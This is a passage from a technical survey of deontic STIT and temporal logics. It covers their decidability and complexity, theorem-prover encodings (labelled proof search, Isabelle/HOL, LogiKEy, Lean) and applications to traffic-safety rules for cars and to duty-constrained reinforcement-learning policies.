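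Other links between the agents' choices require different changes to the model. If A′ reads A's output before acting, their choices belong at different moments. If both need a lock that only one can hold, the model should treat requesting the lock as the choice, since both can request it but they can't both take it. If a coordinating program assigns the work, its choice comes first and may leave A and A′ with only one option each.

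Random sampling can restore formal independence, which requires only that each combination of choices be possible. Two copies that make the same choice 999 times in 1,000 meet this requirement. But the conclusion that A could have filed while its copy waited then depends on a history that almost never happens.

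## Which of these logics can a computer decide, and at what cost?

The report example has only six histories, so a reader can evaluate any formula on it by hand. A company whose agents make thousands of promises a day would need a program to do this, and would use it to answer two kinds of question.

"Are these duties consistent?" is a question of *satisfiability*: is the formula true in at least one model? Suppose A has promised its only free slot to users U and W. The formula

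O_A *serve U* ∧ O_A *serve W* ∧ □¬(*serve U* ∧ *serve W*)

has no model, so a satisfiability test before the second promise would have revealed the conflict. "Does this system meet its duties?" is a question of *model checking*: is the formula true in this particular model?

A logic is *decidable* if some program answers every satisfiability question correctly and always halts. It isn't obvious that such a program exists, because a formula has infinitely many possible models and many are infinite. Model checking involves only one model, so it is usually easier for a finite system.

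Complexity theorists measure cost by how the time or memory needed grows with the length n of the input, in the worst case:

- *polynomial*: time grows like n², n³ or some other fixed power;
- *NP*: a program can check a guessed solution in polynomial time;
- *PSPACE*: memory, but not necessarily time, stays polynomial;
- *EXPTIME*: time grows roughly like 2ⁿ;
- *NEXPTIME*: a program can check a guessed solution in exponential time;
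- *2EXPTIME*: time grows roughly like 2^(2ⁿ), and *2-EXPSPACE* allows that much memory.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. A problem that is complete for EXPTIME, NEXPTIME or 2EXPTIME has no polynomial-time solution, whether or not P equals NP. When n is 20, 2ⁿ is about a million, while 2^(2ⁿ) has more than 315,000 digits. But these growth rates describe the worst case, and a program may decide many ordinary formulas quickly.

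### Checking a deadline

The 2004 deadline duty is cheap to check because it is a CTL formula. If a report that arrives exactly at the deadline counts as on time, O(*filed* ≤ *time3*) is

¬E(¬*filed* U (¬*filed* ∧ *time3* ∧ ¬V)).

Suppose the violation marker V is true at time 3 on h3, h4 and h5 and nowhere else. The checker first lists the moments at time 3 that have neither a report nor a marker, and finds only the last moment of h0. It then works backwards, adding each moment that has no report and is one step before a listed moment. It adds the moments of h0 at times 2 and 1, and then m0. It never adds m1, because nothing after m1 is on the list. The duty is therefore false at m0 and true at m1. The running time is proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula.

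A program that runs forever has an infinite tree, but the checker works on the finite graph of the program's states. That graph can still be huge, since 30 yes-or-no variables give over a billion states. *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic* (Boudou and Lorini, 2018) cites the result that model checking for ATL, the logic of strategies, takes polynomial time if the input lists every state but is EXPTIME-complete if the input is a compact program that generates the states.

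CTL* formulas can combine several conditions on one path, so a checker can no longer just label states one operator at a time, and model checking becomes PSPACE-complete. Stit operators don't raise this complexity. On a finite system, the truth of [A]φ depends only on the present state and A's present action, so a checker can compute it once for each state-action pair and store the result as a label. For example, [A]X *filed* is false at m2 for both "try" and "wait". O_A φ is then true at a state if [A]φ is true there for every permitted action. This extension of the usual CTL* method covers Boudou and Lorini's logic, though they prove no model-checking result for it.

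### What each logic can say

In ATL, ⟨⟨J⟩⟩φ means that the group J has a strategy that ensures φ. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *From ATL to Stit Theory*, explains how to embed ATL in a strategic version of stit. For a single step, ⟨⟨J⟩⟩Xφ amounts to ◇[J]Xφ, so ATL expresses what a group can do but not what it does. At m1, for example, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X *filed* is true on all five histories, including the four on which A waits.

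Stit logic without time can express what an agent does now, but nothing about later moments. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, prove that its satisfiability problem is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for several, with either the Chellas or the deliberative operator.

Lorini's temporal logic, T-STIT, has operators for all later and all earlier moments, but no "next" or "until". Boudou and Lorini add [i] to all of CTL*, for discrete time and full trees. Rong and Ding's logic also has "next" and "until", and adds O_i and an operator for all agents acting together.

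In the table, "marker" means that a logic can express duties only indirectly, through an atom for violations.

| Logic | Later acts | Deadlines | One agent's act | A group's act | Strategies | Duties | Satisfiability | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | only as inevitable or possible | yes | no | no | no | marker | EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |
| CTL* | yes | yes | no | no | no | marker | 2EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
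| ATL | only as something a group can ensure | yes | ability only | ability only | yes | marker | EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |
| Individual STIT, no time | no | no | yes | no | no | marker | NP-complete for one agent, NEXPTIME-complete for more | polynomial |
| Group STIT, no time | no | no | yes | yes | no | marker | undecidable for three or more agents | polynomial |
| T-STIT | yes | for lasting results | yes | all agents together | no | marker | open in 2018 | needs a finite description of the model |
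| CTL* with [i] | yes | yes | yes | no | no | marker | 2EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Deontic STIT with "next" and "until" | yes | yes | yes | all agents together | no | operator O_i | decidable, in 2-EXPSPACE | PSPACE-complete |

The model-checking costs assume a finite system with every state listed.

T-STIT can express a deadline without "until" if the result lasts once achieved. *Filed* is such a result, so the duty to file by time 3 is □G(*time3* → (*filed* ∨ V)). Being on the phone ends with the call, so a duty to phone someone by a deadline needs either "until" or an extra atom that records the call.

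For Boudou and Lorini's logic, the satisfiability test builds an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite trees that represent models of the formula, then checks whether it accepts any tree. The automaton can have about 2^(2ⁿ) states and 2ⁿ acceptance conditions. With s states and p conditions, this second step takes about (s·p)^p steps, which is still double exponential in n. Testing satisfiability in CTL* already takes double exponential time in the worst case, so adding individual agency does not raise the worst-case complexity. The method requires discrete time.

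### Why groups cause trouble

A group's choice is the overlap of its members' choices. In *Fixing Group STIT*, Khaitovich (2023) represents each agent's available actions as one dimension of a space. With three agents A, B and C, each joint action is a point (x, y, z), where x is A's action, y is B's and z is C's.

The operator [A] keeps x fixed while y and z vary, so it ranges over a plane. The operator for B and C together keeps y and z fixed while x varies, so it ranges over a line. The three pairs of agents therefore give three operators, each ranging along one axis. These are the operators of the logic S5³, which work much like "for every x", "for every y" and "for every z" in a first-order formula with three variables. Logicians already knew that no program can decide satisfiability for S5³.

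Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, use this picture to prove that group STIT with three agents is undecidable. They translate each S5³ operator into the stit operator for "everyone but one agent". Because several histories can share one joint action, they also add a condition that the joint action settles every atom in the formula. The translated formula has a stit model exactly when the original has an S5³ model, so a program that decided group STIT would also decide S5³, which is impossible. The same argument works for any larger number of agents. They also prove that no finite set of axioms is enough for group STIT with three or more agents.

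The individual operators don't cause this problem because they carry little information when nested. Any two planes for different agents meet, so one can get from any point to any other by moving within a plane for A and then within a plane for B. Therefore [A][B]φ is equivalent to □φ, and A can see to it that B sees to something only if that thing is settled. Group operators follow a more general law: [J][I]φ is equivalent to [J ∩ I]φ, where J ∩ I contains the agents in both groups. Nesting the operator for A and B together with another group's operator can therefore produce the operator for A alone instead of □.

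With only two agents, A and B, "everyone but A" is B, and the only group with more than one member contains all the agents. Ciuni and Lorini (2018), in *Comparing semantics for temporal STIT logic*, note that stit without time remains decidable when an operator for all agents together is added. That is one reason T-STIT has no other group operator.

Boudou and Lorini show that even with time added, their logic is undecidable for three or more agents if it includes operators for pairs of agents. Their proof replaces each atom p with Xp ("p is true at the next moment"), because an atom's truth in their logic depends only on the moment and so can't differ between choices made at that moment.

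This matters for responsibility because the earlier example, in which three people push Dan off a cliff and any two pushes are enough, involves claims about pairs. A checker can test such claims on a given finite system, but no program can determine in every case whether a list of them is consistent.

### From infinitely many states to finitely many

Rong and Ding prove that their logic is decidable by *filtration*, which merges states that the formula under test cannot tell apart.

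The proof begins with the *canonical model*, whose states are all the maximal consistent sets of formulas, meaning the complete descriptions that the axioms allow. If the axioms don't rule out a formula φ, some state contains it. But the canonical model is infinite, and a state may contain "p, now or later" even though neither it nor any later state contains p.

They then collect a finite set Σ of relevant formulas, containing the parts of φ, their negations and a few additions, such as [i]ψ for each O_i ψ. The size of Σ grows in proportion to the length of φ. They merge two states if both contain the same formulas from Σ and the same subsets of Σ occur among the alternatives to each. There are at most 2^|Σ| subsets and 2^(2^|Σ|) sets of subsets, so finitely many states remain. In the merged model, every "now or later" formula has a path to its goal.

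Merging also disrupts the order of time. A merged state can have several predecessors and successors, so the states form a graph that may contain loops. Rong and Ding *unravel* this graph by turning infinite paths into histories. They keep only the paths on which every "until" formula is eventually satisfied. Any finite path can be extended into one of these by satisfying its unmet "until" formulas one at a time.

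After this step, the joint choice of all agents may still narrow the outcomes further than the overlap of their individual choices does. Rong and Ding fix this by splitting choices into finer ones. With two agents and m possible outcomes, each agent attaches a number from 0 to m − 1 to its choice, and the remainder when the sum is divided by m selects the outcome. The agents determine the outcome together, but neither can do so alone, because the other's number can produce any remainder.

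A program can therefore list every graph up to the maximum size and test each one. This takes double exponential memory, so the problem is in 2EXPSPACE. Guessing one graph and checking it improves the bound to nondeterministic double exponential time. Rong and Ding believe the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, but they don't prove it.

Translating duties into Boudou and Lorini's logic gives a 2EXPTIME bound for full trees. Let *ok_i* mean that agent i's previous choice was permitted. O_i φ then becomes □(X *ok_i* → φ), which means that φ holds on every history that begins with a permitted choice. Two conditions must also hold at every moment: ◇X *ok_i*, so that at least one choice is permitted, and X *ok_i* → [i]X *ok_i*, so that permission applies to whole choice cells. The translation adds little to the length of the formula, so these duties don't raise the worst-case complexity. The translation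 doesn't cover Rong and Ding's operator for all agents together.

### Two kinds of tree, two answers

Unravelling only some of the paths produces a bundled tree, in which some maximal paths don't count as histories. Ciuni and Lorini prove that three general semantics for T-STIT, one of them based on bundled trees, make the same formulas valid. For discrete time, the interpreted systems that Rong and Ding use also agree with bundled trees. Full trees do not, and Ciuni and Lorini illustrate the difference with the formula

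□G(φ → ◇Fφ) → ◇G(φ → Fφ).

In the earlier example, the report has no deadline and A can put it off at every step. Let φ be *unfiled*, meaning that the report is not in, and suppose A needs one step to prepare, so that φ is true at time 1 on every history. The first half of the formula is then true, since A can always wait once more. The second half means that on some history, every later moment at which the report is unfiled is followed by another. Only the history on which A never files satisfies this, so the formula is true in the full tree and false in a bundle that omits that history.

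The formula is valid on all discrete full trees because we can build the required history step by step. We start at a moment where φ is true, choose a continuation that reaches another such moment, and repeat. The chosen stretches form one endless path, and in a full tree every endless path from the root is a history.

The result of a consistency test may therefore depend on the choice of trees. In Rong and Ding's logic, a report can be inevitable even though A can always postpone it once more, but in Boudou and Lorini's logic this is a contradiction. Ciuni and Lorini defend bundles using a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player is certain to stop cooperating some time after the other defects, but with no limit on how long that takes.

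A promise with a fixed date avoids this problem. If atoms depend only on the moment, a formula whose only temporal operator is X has the same truth value in a bundled tree and in the full tree, because every moment lies on some history in the bundle.

Discreteness also affects which formulas are valid. Suppose φ is true now and always has been. In discrete time, φ will still have always been true at the next moment. In continuous time, there may be no later moment at which φ has always been true, because φ could become false immediately after now.

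Rong and Ding's result doesn't settle whether T-STIT is decidable, since T-STIT can refer to the past and doesn't require discrete time.

### Promises that are cheap to check

CTL can express deadline duties with a violation marker, as well as standing rules that create them. For example, AG(*request* → O(*filed* ≤ *closing*)) means that every request creates a duty to file by closing time. CTL can also express a duty to try, if the next state records what A did. If *last chance* is true only at m2, the formula is AG(*last chance* → AX(*tried* ∨ V)).

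A test of whether such duties are consistent must also require that some history reach time 3 without a violation marker, written E(¬V U (*time3* ∧ ¬V)). Without this condition, even deadline duties that A cannot jointly meet, like those for U's and W's reports, have a model, because the marker can appear on every history. Adding the condition keeps the formula in CTL.

ATL can express the power to make a promise. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X O(*filed* ≤ *time3*) means that A can give itself the deadline duty in one step. Broersen's strategic duties with penalties can also be expressed in ATL, so a program can check them in polynomial time on an explicit model.

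Individual STIT with X as its only temporal operator is enough to express what A's own choice guarantees by a fixed date, as in [A]XX *filed*. Boudou and Lorini report that its satisfiability problem is NEXPTIME-complete. But the formula needs one X for each step, so a deadline 24 hours away would need 86,400 of them if the clock ticks every second. It is better to put the clock in the model and use an atom such as *time3*.

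The undated promise "I will file it" requires CTL*, as does the condition that the server keeps coming back up. Lorini's commitments are harder to match to a logic because their marker can differ between two histories through the same moment. Rong and Ding's language allows atoms to vary in this way, unlike Boudou and Lorini's, and has every operator that the definition of a commitment uses. A program can therefore decide whether a set of Lorini's commitments is consistent, although the only proven bounds are at least double exponential.

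## What can theorem provers do with deontic STIT?

A proof of decidability shows that a suitable program exists, but that program may be impractical. The one that follows from Rong and Ding's proof lists every graph up to a double exponential size. A practical prover has to work from the formula itself, and there are two ways to build one. One is to design a proof system for deontic STIT alone, with rules that a program applies backwards from the formula. The other is to translate deontic STIT into a richer logic that already has good provers.

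In 2005, Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello made an early attempt in a paper on ethical robots. They encoded proof rules for Horty's deontic STIT in Athena, a general-purpose proof system, which could then check a proof step by step. Lyon and van Berkel point out that the paper did not specify a proof search that was certain to halt, and that a failed search came with no explanation.

### Searching for a countermodel

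Lyon and van Berkel's algorithm tests a formula by trying to make it false. It works on *labelled sequents*, written R ⇒ Γ. The labels w, u, v stand for histories through one moment. R contains facts about these histories, such as "w and u are in the same choice cell of agent i" or "u is permitted to i". Γ contains labelled formulas, such as w: φ. The sequent means that if all the facts in R hold, at least one formula in Γ is true at its history. To refute it, the algorithm must make every formula in Γ false while keeping every fact in R.

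| To make this false at w | the algorithm adds |
|---|---|
| □φ | a new history where φ is false |
| [i]φ | a new history in i's cell at w where φ is false |
| O_i φ | a new history permitted to i where φ is false |
| ◇φ | no new history, but φ must be false at all of them |

Further rules come from three conditions on models: every agent has a permitted history, permission covers whole choice cells, and every combination of the agents' choices contains a history. An optional rule limits how many choices each agent has.

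A branch of the search closes when a formula would have to be both true and false at the same history. If every branch closes, the steps in reverse order form a proof. If a branch stays open and no rule can add anything to it, it provides a countermodel.

Consider agent A at m1, which has promised a report by time 3 and can file now or wait. The language has no temporal operators, so "the report will be in by time 3" has to be a single atom, *report*, true on h1 and h2. Let *file* be true on h1 only, where A files at once. Does A's duty to deliver imply a duty to file now, given that A guarantees the report only by filing? The formula is

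(O_A *report* ∧ □([A] *report* → *file*)) → O_A *file*.

Without the steps that make no difference, the search runs as follows:

1. Suppose the formula is false at w. Then both premises are true there and O_A *file* is false.
2. Because O_A *file* is false, there is a permitted history u where *file* is false.
3. By the second premise, either *file* is true at u or [A] *report* is false at u. The first option contradicts step 2, so that branch closes.
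4. On the other branch, A's cell at u contains a history v where *report* is false.
5. Permission covers whole cells, so v is permitted too.
6. O_A *report* requires *report* to be true at every permitted history, including v. This branch closes as well.

The formula is therefore valid, and step 5 shows why a promise of "by time 3" forbids A to wait. Without the rule used in step 5, the search would end in a countermodel where u is permitted and v is not. Van Berkel and Lyon give calculi without this rule for weaker logics.

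The proof fails if we replace the second premise with □(*file* → *report*), which means only that filing brings the report. At step 3, *report* must then be true at u and *file* false, which is consistent. The search ends with a countermodel in which A's permitted choice delivers the report in some other way, so a modeller can see which fact was missing. Lyon and van Berkel's own example has the same form. Yara has promised to return a friend's hammer before noon and wonders whether she ought to walk there. She ought to walk if she can be on time only by walking, but it isn't enough that walking would get her there on time.

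### Why the search can run forever

The algorithm never finishes trying to refute ◇[1]p ∨ ◇[2]q, which means "agent 1 can guarantee p or agent 2 can guarantee q", although a single history where p and q are both false would refute it. The algorithm has to make [1]p and [2]q false at every history. From w, it adds a history u1 in agent 1's cell where p is false. But [2]q must be false at u1 too, so it adds u2 in agent 2's cell where q is false. Then [1]p must be false at u2, so it adds u3 where p is false, and so on. According to Lyon and van Berkel, the same formula causes trouble for an earlier procedure by Negri and Pavlović for STIT without duties.

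Their remedy is *loop-checking*. The algorithm records which history gave rise to which and compares each new history with its ancestors. Here u3 has the same formulas and permissions as u1, so the algorithm blocks u3 and adds nothing further from it. If the search ends without a contradiction, u1 takes the place of u3 in the countermodel. Every formula in the search is part of the original one, so only finitely many combinations are possible and every chain eventually repeats.

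The independence of agents could cause another loop, because a history added for one combination of choices creates further combinations. The algorithm therefore applies the independence rule only to histories that this rule did not add. This is enough because a history added for independence always lies in existing cells.

Lyon (2021), in *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications*, had already presented both the calculi and proof-search algorithms for deontic STIT. In the 2024 version, Lyon and van Berkel still leave writing and testing a prover to future work, so they give no running times for a problem that is known to be hard in the worst case.

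### One moment at a time

The algorithm handles any number of agents but only one moment. The deadlines "before noon" in Yara's promise and "by time 3" in *report* are hidden inside atoms. A prover of this kind can't derive that a duty A hasn't met at m1 still holds at m2, or that a deadline has passed. It can't even connect the atom *report* at m1 with the report's arrival at time 3. The modeller has to supply the facts and duties again for each moment.

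Lyon and van Berkel also use the search to check, within a single moment, whether an agent's planned choice complies with the agent's duties. It does if those duties and the known facts do not imply a duty to avoid the choice. For instance, Yara may drive because nothing in her list of facts counts against driving.

This test can pass actions it should reject when the list is incomplete. Suppose the list for m1 contains only A's duty to deliver and its two options, filing and waiting. The test then counts waiting as compliant. The search can derive a duty not to wait only after the modeller adds that waiting doesn't guarantee the report. An agent that checks its own plans this way could therefore approve a plan only because the list lacks a relevant fact.

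A theorem prover can also check whether an agent can meet all its duties together. Yara has also promised to collect a parcel from a post office that closes at noon, and she can't keep both promises, so the prover derives a contradiction. It makes sense to run this check first, because contradictory duties imply every other duty.

### Temporal STIT in Isabelle/HOL

Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant for higher-order logic, which allows quantification over properties and functions as well as objects. Its tool Sledgehammer passes statements to automatic provers, and Nitpick, another of its tools, searches for finite countermodels. In *Deontic Agency and Moral Luck*, Meder (2018) used both tools on Lorini's temporal logic T-STIT with two agents.

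In this encoding a formula is a function from *worlds* to truth values, where a world plays the part of a moment and a history together. Relations between worlds represent "at the same moment", "in the same choice cell of A" and "later". At a world w, [A]F *filed* becomes

∀v (w and v are in the same cell of A → ∃u (u is later than v ∧ *filed*(u))).

This is an ordinary higher-order statement, so Isabelle needs no special rules for agency. Meder encoded the Chellas and deliberative stits, an operator for both agents acting together, and operators for past and future.

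Sledgehammer proved most of Lorini's axioms and nearly all the principles that Meder took from Horty's book. Nitpick refuted, with just two worlds, the claim that an agent who can guarantee "φ or ψ" can guarantee one of them. (At m2, A can guarantee that the server is up or down, but not either one.)

Sledgehammer found no proof of the axiom of independence, and Nitpick found no countermodel, but the axiom can be proved by hand in a few lines. Suppose A guarantees φ at one world of a moment and B guarantees ψ at another. The encoded condition on models ensures that there is a third world that is in A's cell at the first and in B's cell at the second, and both guarantees hold at that third world. So the axiom is true in the encoding, and the automatic search missed the proof. A search with Lyon and van Berkel's algorithm, by contrast, always ends in an answer.

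Time caused a worse difficulty. In Lorini's models every moment has a later one and no moment is later than itself, so every model is infinite. Nitpick searches only finite models, so it could not find one that met all the conditions. Meder therefore dropped the requirement that time never ends, which makes some of Lorini's axioms fail. At a last moment, "the report will always be in" and "the report will always be missing" are both true, because nothing comes later.

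An embedding is *faithful* if the formulas provable in it are exactly the theorems of the original logic. Meder left faithfulness unproved, and without endless time the encoding can't be faithful to T-STIT as Lorini defined it. The thesis also gives two alternative definitions of ◇φ, one of which is printed with "if" where it should have "and". It means "there is a world v such that *if* v is at the same moment, φ holds at v", which is true whenever any world belongs to a different moment. At time 3 on h3, this definition would make "the report may be in" true even though the report is settled as missing.

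### Norms as pairs

T-STIT has no operator for duty, so Meder took obligations from *input/output logic*, in which a norm pairs a condition with a duty and is neither true nor false. Given some facts, the logic outputs the duties whose conditions are met and whatever follows from them. With the norm (*promised*, [A]F *filed*), it outputs [A]F *filed* once A has promised. It still does at m2, where A can no longer guarantee that the report is filed, because the output doesn't depend on what A can do. In this respect it fits ordinary promising better than O_A, which lapses at m2.

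Meder's main test case is a drunk driver subject to a norm that everyone must always drive carefully. The logic outputs that he ought to be *able* to drive carefully, but the facts include that he isn't, and Meder counts this as a violation. If he then hits a child who runs into the road, he has two violations, while an equally drunk driver who meets nobody has one.

Meder encoded two ways of computing the output. The simpler one doesn't reason by cases, so if rain and snow each require A to send a warning, it doesn't derive a duty to warn from "rain or snow". It also often timed out. In one example, two drivers approach each other on a single-lane road and avoid a crash only if exactly one swerves. Sledgehammer could derive their duties only after Meder had specified the exact model. The other method does reason by cases, and it gave the right answer in every example Meder tried.

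In one of these examples, an emergency obliges one hospital worker to lock the windows and another to open the security doors. Sledgehammer derived that the two together ought to see to both. The reverse inference fails, because a duty for all agents together doesn't give each of them a duty to achieve the result alone. If A and the server jointly had to get the report filed at m2, it would not follow that A had to guarantee it.

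### LogiKEy and Lean

LogiKEy, a programme for reasoning about ethics and law, uses the same method as Meder. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes how it embeds the main kinds of deontic logic in higher-order logic, using Isabelle/HOL and the prover Leo-III. The paper acknowledges that embedding a logic for the first time is difficult, but argues that small changes are then easy to make and test. This is an advantage when nobody agrees on the right logic of duty. A new operator needs only a definition in an embedding, whereas a dedicated calculus may need a new proof that the search halts. However, an embedding doesn't guarantee that the prover will find an answer.

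The programme is still active. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) continues its earlier work on conditional norms, and *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) applies it to teaching.

| Tool | Form | Time | Deadlines | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horty's logic in Athena (2005) | software that checks proofs | no | no | yes |
| Labelled proof search (2024) | algorithm on paper | no | only inside an atom | yes |
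| T-STIT in Isabelle/HOL (2018) | software | yes | expressible, but no example | two |
| LogiKEy | software | depends on the embedded logic | depends on the embedded logic | depends on the embedded logic |

Much recent work on related logics uses Lean, another proof assistant. Oltean, Macovei and Leustean (2026), in *Formalizing a Many-Sorted Hybrid Polyadic Modal Logic in Lean*, present a general modal logic with a machine-checked proof of soundness, and use it to reason about programs and security protocols. They also apply it to the modal logic S5. Since □ and [i] both obey the laws of S5, a single-moment STIT might be built on this application by adding independence and permissions. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) embeds higher-order modal logic in Lean, much as LogiKEy does in Isabelle. *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (2026) cites Lean formalizations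 of linear temporal logic and of coalition logic, which describes what groups can bring about in one step.

Nobody seems to have formalized deontic STIT itself in Lean, or to have repeated Meder's experiment with newer provers. The 2018 time-outs are poor evidence of what current provers could do, especially because the one axiom left undecided has a short proof. Rong and Ding's logic would be a good candidate for a new embedding, because it already combines "next" and "until" with O_i. The deadline duty O(*filed* ≤ *time3*) would also be easy to define in higher-order logic, because its truth condition quantifies only over present and later worlds.

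## What happens when cars and learning agents are checked against such obligations?

An engineer usually starts from a system, such as a car's controller or a trained agent, rather than from formulas as a theorem prover does. The engineer wants to know which duties the system has and whether it meets them. Researchers have studied these questions using Horty's logic for cars, a probabilistic version of it for learning agents, and extensions of CTL for commitments between programs.

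### Traffic rules as duties

Mobileye, a division of Intel, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules meant to prevent all collisions if every car follows them. In 2020 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas expressed four of the six rules in Horty's logic, with CTL* for the temporal parts. They considered the other two rules too vague to formalize.

| Rule | Formal version, in words |
|---|---|
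| 1. Do not hit anyone from behind | The car ought to refrain from hitting anyone from behind |
| 2. Do not cut in recklessly | The car ought to see to it that it never cuts in recklessly |
| 3. Right of way is given, not taken | The cars together ought to grant someone the right of way, and each car ought to see to it that it never proceeds without a grant |
| 6. Do not wait forever for a perfect gap | A car that wants to change lanes must not deliberately guarantee that it will hold back until others let it in |

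The final version of rule 1 requires only that the car, c, not deliberately see to a collision, in the sense of the deliberative stit. It replaces the obvious formula, O_c ¬*hit*, because a car may end up, through no fault of its own, in a situation where a collision is unavoidable and no controller can meet that duty. Under the final version, the duty becomes trivial once a collision is settled, since nobody then deliberately sees to it. However, this version also lets a car tailgate at high speed, because the car in front may never brake and a collision is therefore not guaranteed.

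For rule 3, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first gave each car a duty not to proceed unless all the others had given way. If a car is sliding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, the logic implies that it ought to see to it that all the others give way, which it can't control. The version in the table is meant to avoid this, but by the same reasoning, a sliding car that ought never to proceed without a grant ought to see to it that it has one.

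Rules 3 and 6 also conflict. Suppose a car wants to change lanes. Under rule 3, each of its optimal choices guarantees that it won't move over before it has the right of way, and so guarantees that it waits. Under rule 6, no optimal choice may deliberately guarantee waiting. Both duties can hold only if waiting is already settled, so that the car has no chance of pushing in. The 2020 paper states instead that both can hold when every optimal choice leaves open a history on which the car later pushes in, provided that pushing in would not be optimal at that later moment. But by the paper's own definition of duty, the duty under rule 3 does not hold if an optimal choice leaves such a history open.

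The paper's main criticism of RSS concerns accidents between other cars. Under RSS, a car is responsible only for avoiding its own collisions. Suppose a car brakes repeatedly and the car behind it does the same, until a third car runs into the second. RSS doesn't require the first car to refrain from facilitating such an accident. In stit logic, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that RSS in effect allows a car to facilitate accidents. The equivalence is correct, but their formula represents facilitating an accident as deliberately seeing to it. Repeated braking doesn't guarantee an accident, since the drivers behind could still avoid one. Canavotto's notion of an action expected to have a result would fit this case better.

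Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, revise the formalization and add a permission to drive assertively. They still find that RSS allows a car to facilitate an accident.

### Computing a car's duties

The 2020 checker represents a system as a finite automaton. Each transition has an action and a weight, and a further rule combines the weights along a run into the value of that history. For example, the weight might be the time left before a collision, and the value of a history the shortest such time along it. To test whether the system has a duty at its starting state, the checker

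1. builds, for each action available there, an automaton whose runs all begin with that action;
2. computes the lowest and highest values of those runs;
3. discards an action if some other action's lowest value is above its highest;
4. uses CTL* model checking to test whether all runs of each remaining action satisfy the formula.

If they all do, the system has the duty. The running time grows linearly with the number of starting actions and the size of the automaton, and exponentially with the length of the formula. Computing the lowest and highest values adds time that depends on how the weights are combined.

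Step 3 does not match Horty's definition, which compares choices separately for each combination of the other agents' choices. At m2 in the report example, A ought to try, because trying is better whether the server is up or down. But the checker keeps both actions and finds no duty to try, because the lowest value of trying (1) is not above the highest value of waiting (4). Ties cause a similar error. If h1 and h2 are both worth 10, filing at m1 strictly dominates waiting, but the checker does not rule out waiting, because 10 is not above 10. The checker can therefore miss duties, though any duty it reports follows from the values.

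The 2021 version adds a checker for conditional duties and proves that unmet duties carry over to later moments in certain patterns. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas implemented both checkers and ran them on a published highway-driving controller.

### Duties for an agent that learns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it. The usual model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which specifies the states the agent can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for entering each state. A *policy* selects an action for every state. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

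Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe how to turn an MDP into a stit model. The starting state becomes the first moment, and its possible successors become the next moments. Each visit to a state gets its own moment in the tree. The actions available in a state become the choice cells at the corresponding moment, the transition probabilities go on the branches, and the rewards along a history determine its value. The model has only one agent, and everyone else is part of the environment's chance behaviour.

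The duties come from *expected act utilitarianism*, a logic that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced in 2022 in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*. It rates an action K at a moment m by

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · max Q(K′),

where the sum covers the moments m′ that K can lead to, and the maximum covers the actions K′ available at m′. In words, the quality of an action is the average quality of what it leads to, assuming that the agent always acts optimally later. The optimal actions are those with the highest quality, and the agent ought to see to whatever they all guarantee. The content of a duty can include a probability, as in "see to it that the report arrives with probability at least 0.9".

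Suppose a report filed at m1 lacks the latest figures and is worth 9, the other values are as before, and the server will be up with probability 0.95. Waiting and then trying is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 9.55 on average, so A ought to wait. Under this policy, A delivers by time 3 with probability 0.95, so at m1 it has a duty to deliver with probability at least 0.9, and it still has that duty at m2. Unlike O_A XX *filed*, this duty includes a probability, so it neither forbids waiting nor lapses after A waits. The user would have to accept that a promise to deliver means a promise to be 90 per cent reliable.

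### Changing a policy to satisfy a duty

Makarova and Abbas look for the policy that earns the most reward among those that satisfy a duty. In their example, a home-care robot earns reward for finishing tasks quickly, but social norms require that breakfast usually follow the shower. Their algorithm handles duties of the form "with probability at least λ, φ holds until ψ does". It starts from a policy that satisfies the duty and goes through the states one at a time. For each action available in a state, it computes the probability of success if the agent took that action once and then followed the current policy. It rejects actions for which this probability is below λ, and adopts the most rewarding of the rest if that raises the expected reward.

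The paper's theorem is that this process ends in a policy that satisfies the duty and that no single permitted change can improve. The proof assumes that an action that passes the test once is safe to adopt permanently, but it may not be. Suppose A can file a report or revise it, and faces the same choice after each revision. A filed report brings a reward of 1 at every later step, each revision brings 5, and the discount is 10 per cent per step. A has a duty to file eventually with probability at least 0.9, and its starting policy is to file at once. Revising passes the test, because after one revision the old policy would file the report. Revising forever is worth about 23.7 and filing is worth 9, so the algorithm switches to revising, and A never files. The algorithm can't switch back, because filing would lower the reward. To prevent this, it would have to test the whole changed policy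 before adopting it.

The experiments use a four-state MDP and a six-state MDP that models a robot on a grid. Makarova and Abbas found the true optimum for each by listing every policy.

| MDP | Duty | Best value | Result without random exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | reach s3 with probability at least 0.4 | 71.05 | found the best policy |
| Four states | reach s2 without first entering s3, with probability at least 0.56 | 69.98 | found the best policy |
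| Six states | reach s2 with probability at least 0.3 | 78.71 | stopped at 26.03 |
| Six states | reach the goal without first entering a hazard, with probability at least 0.85 | 168.42 | stopped at a local optimum |

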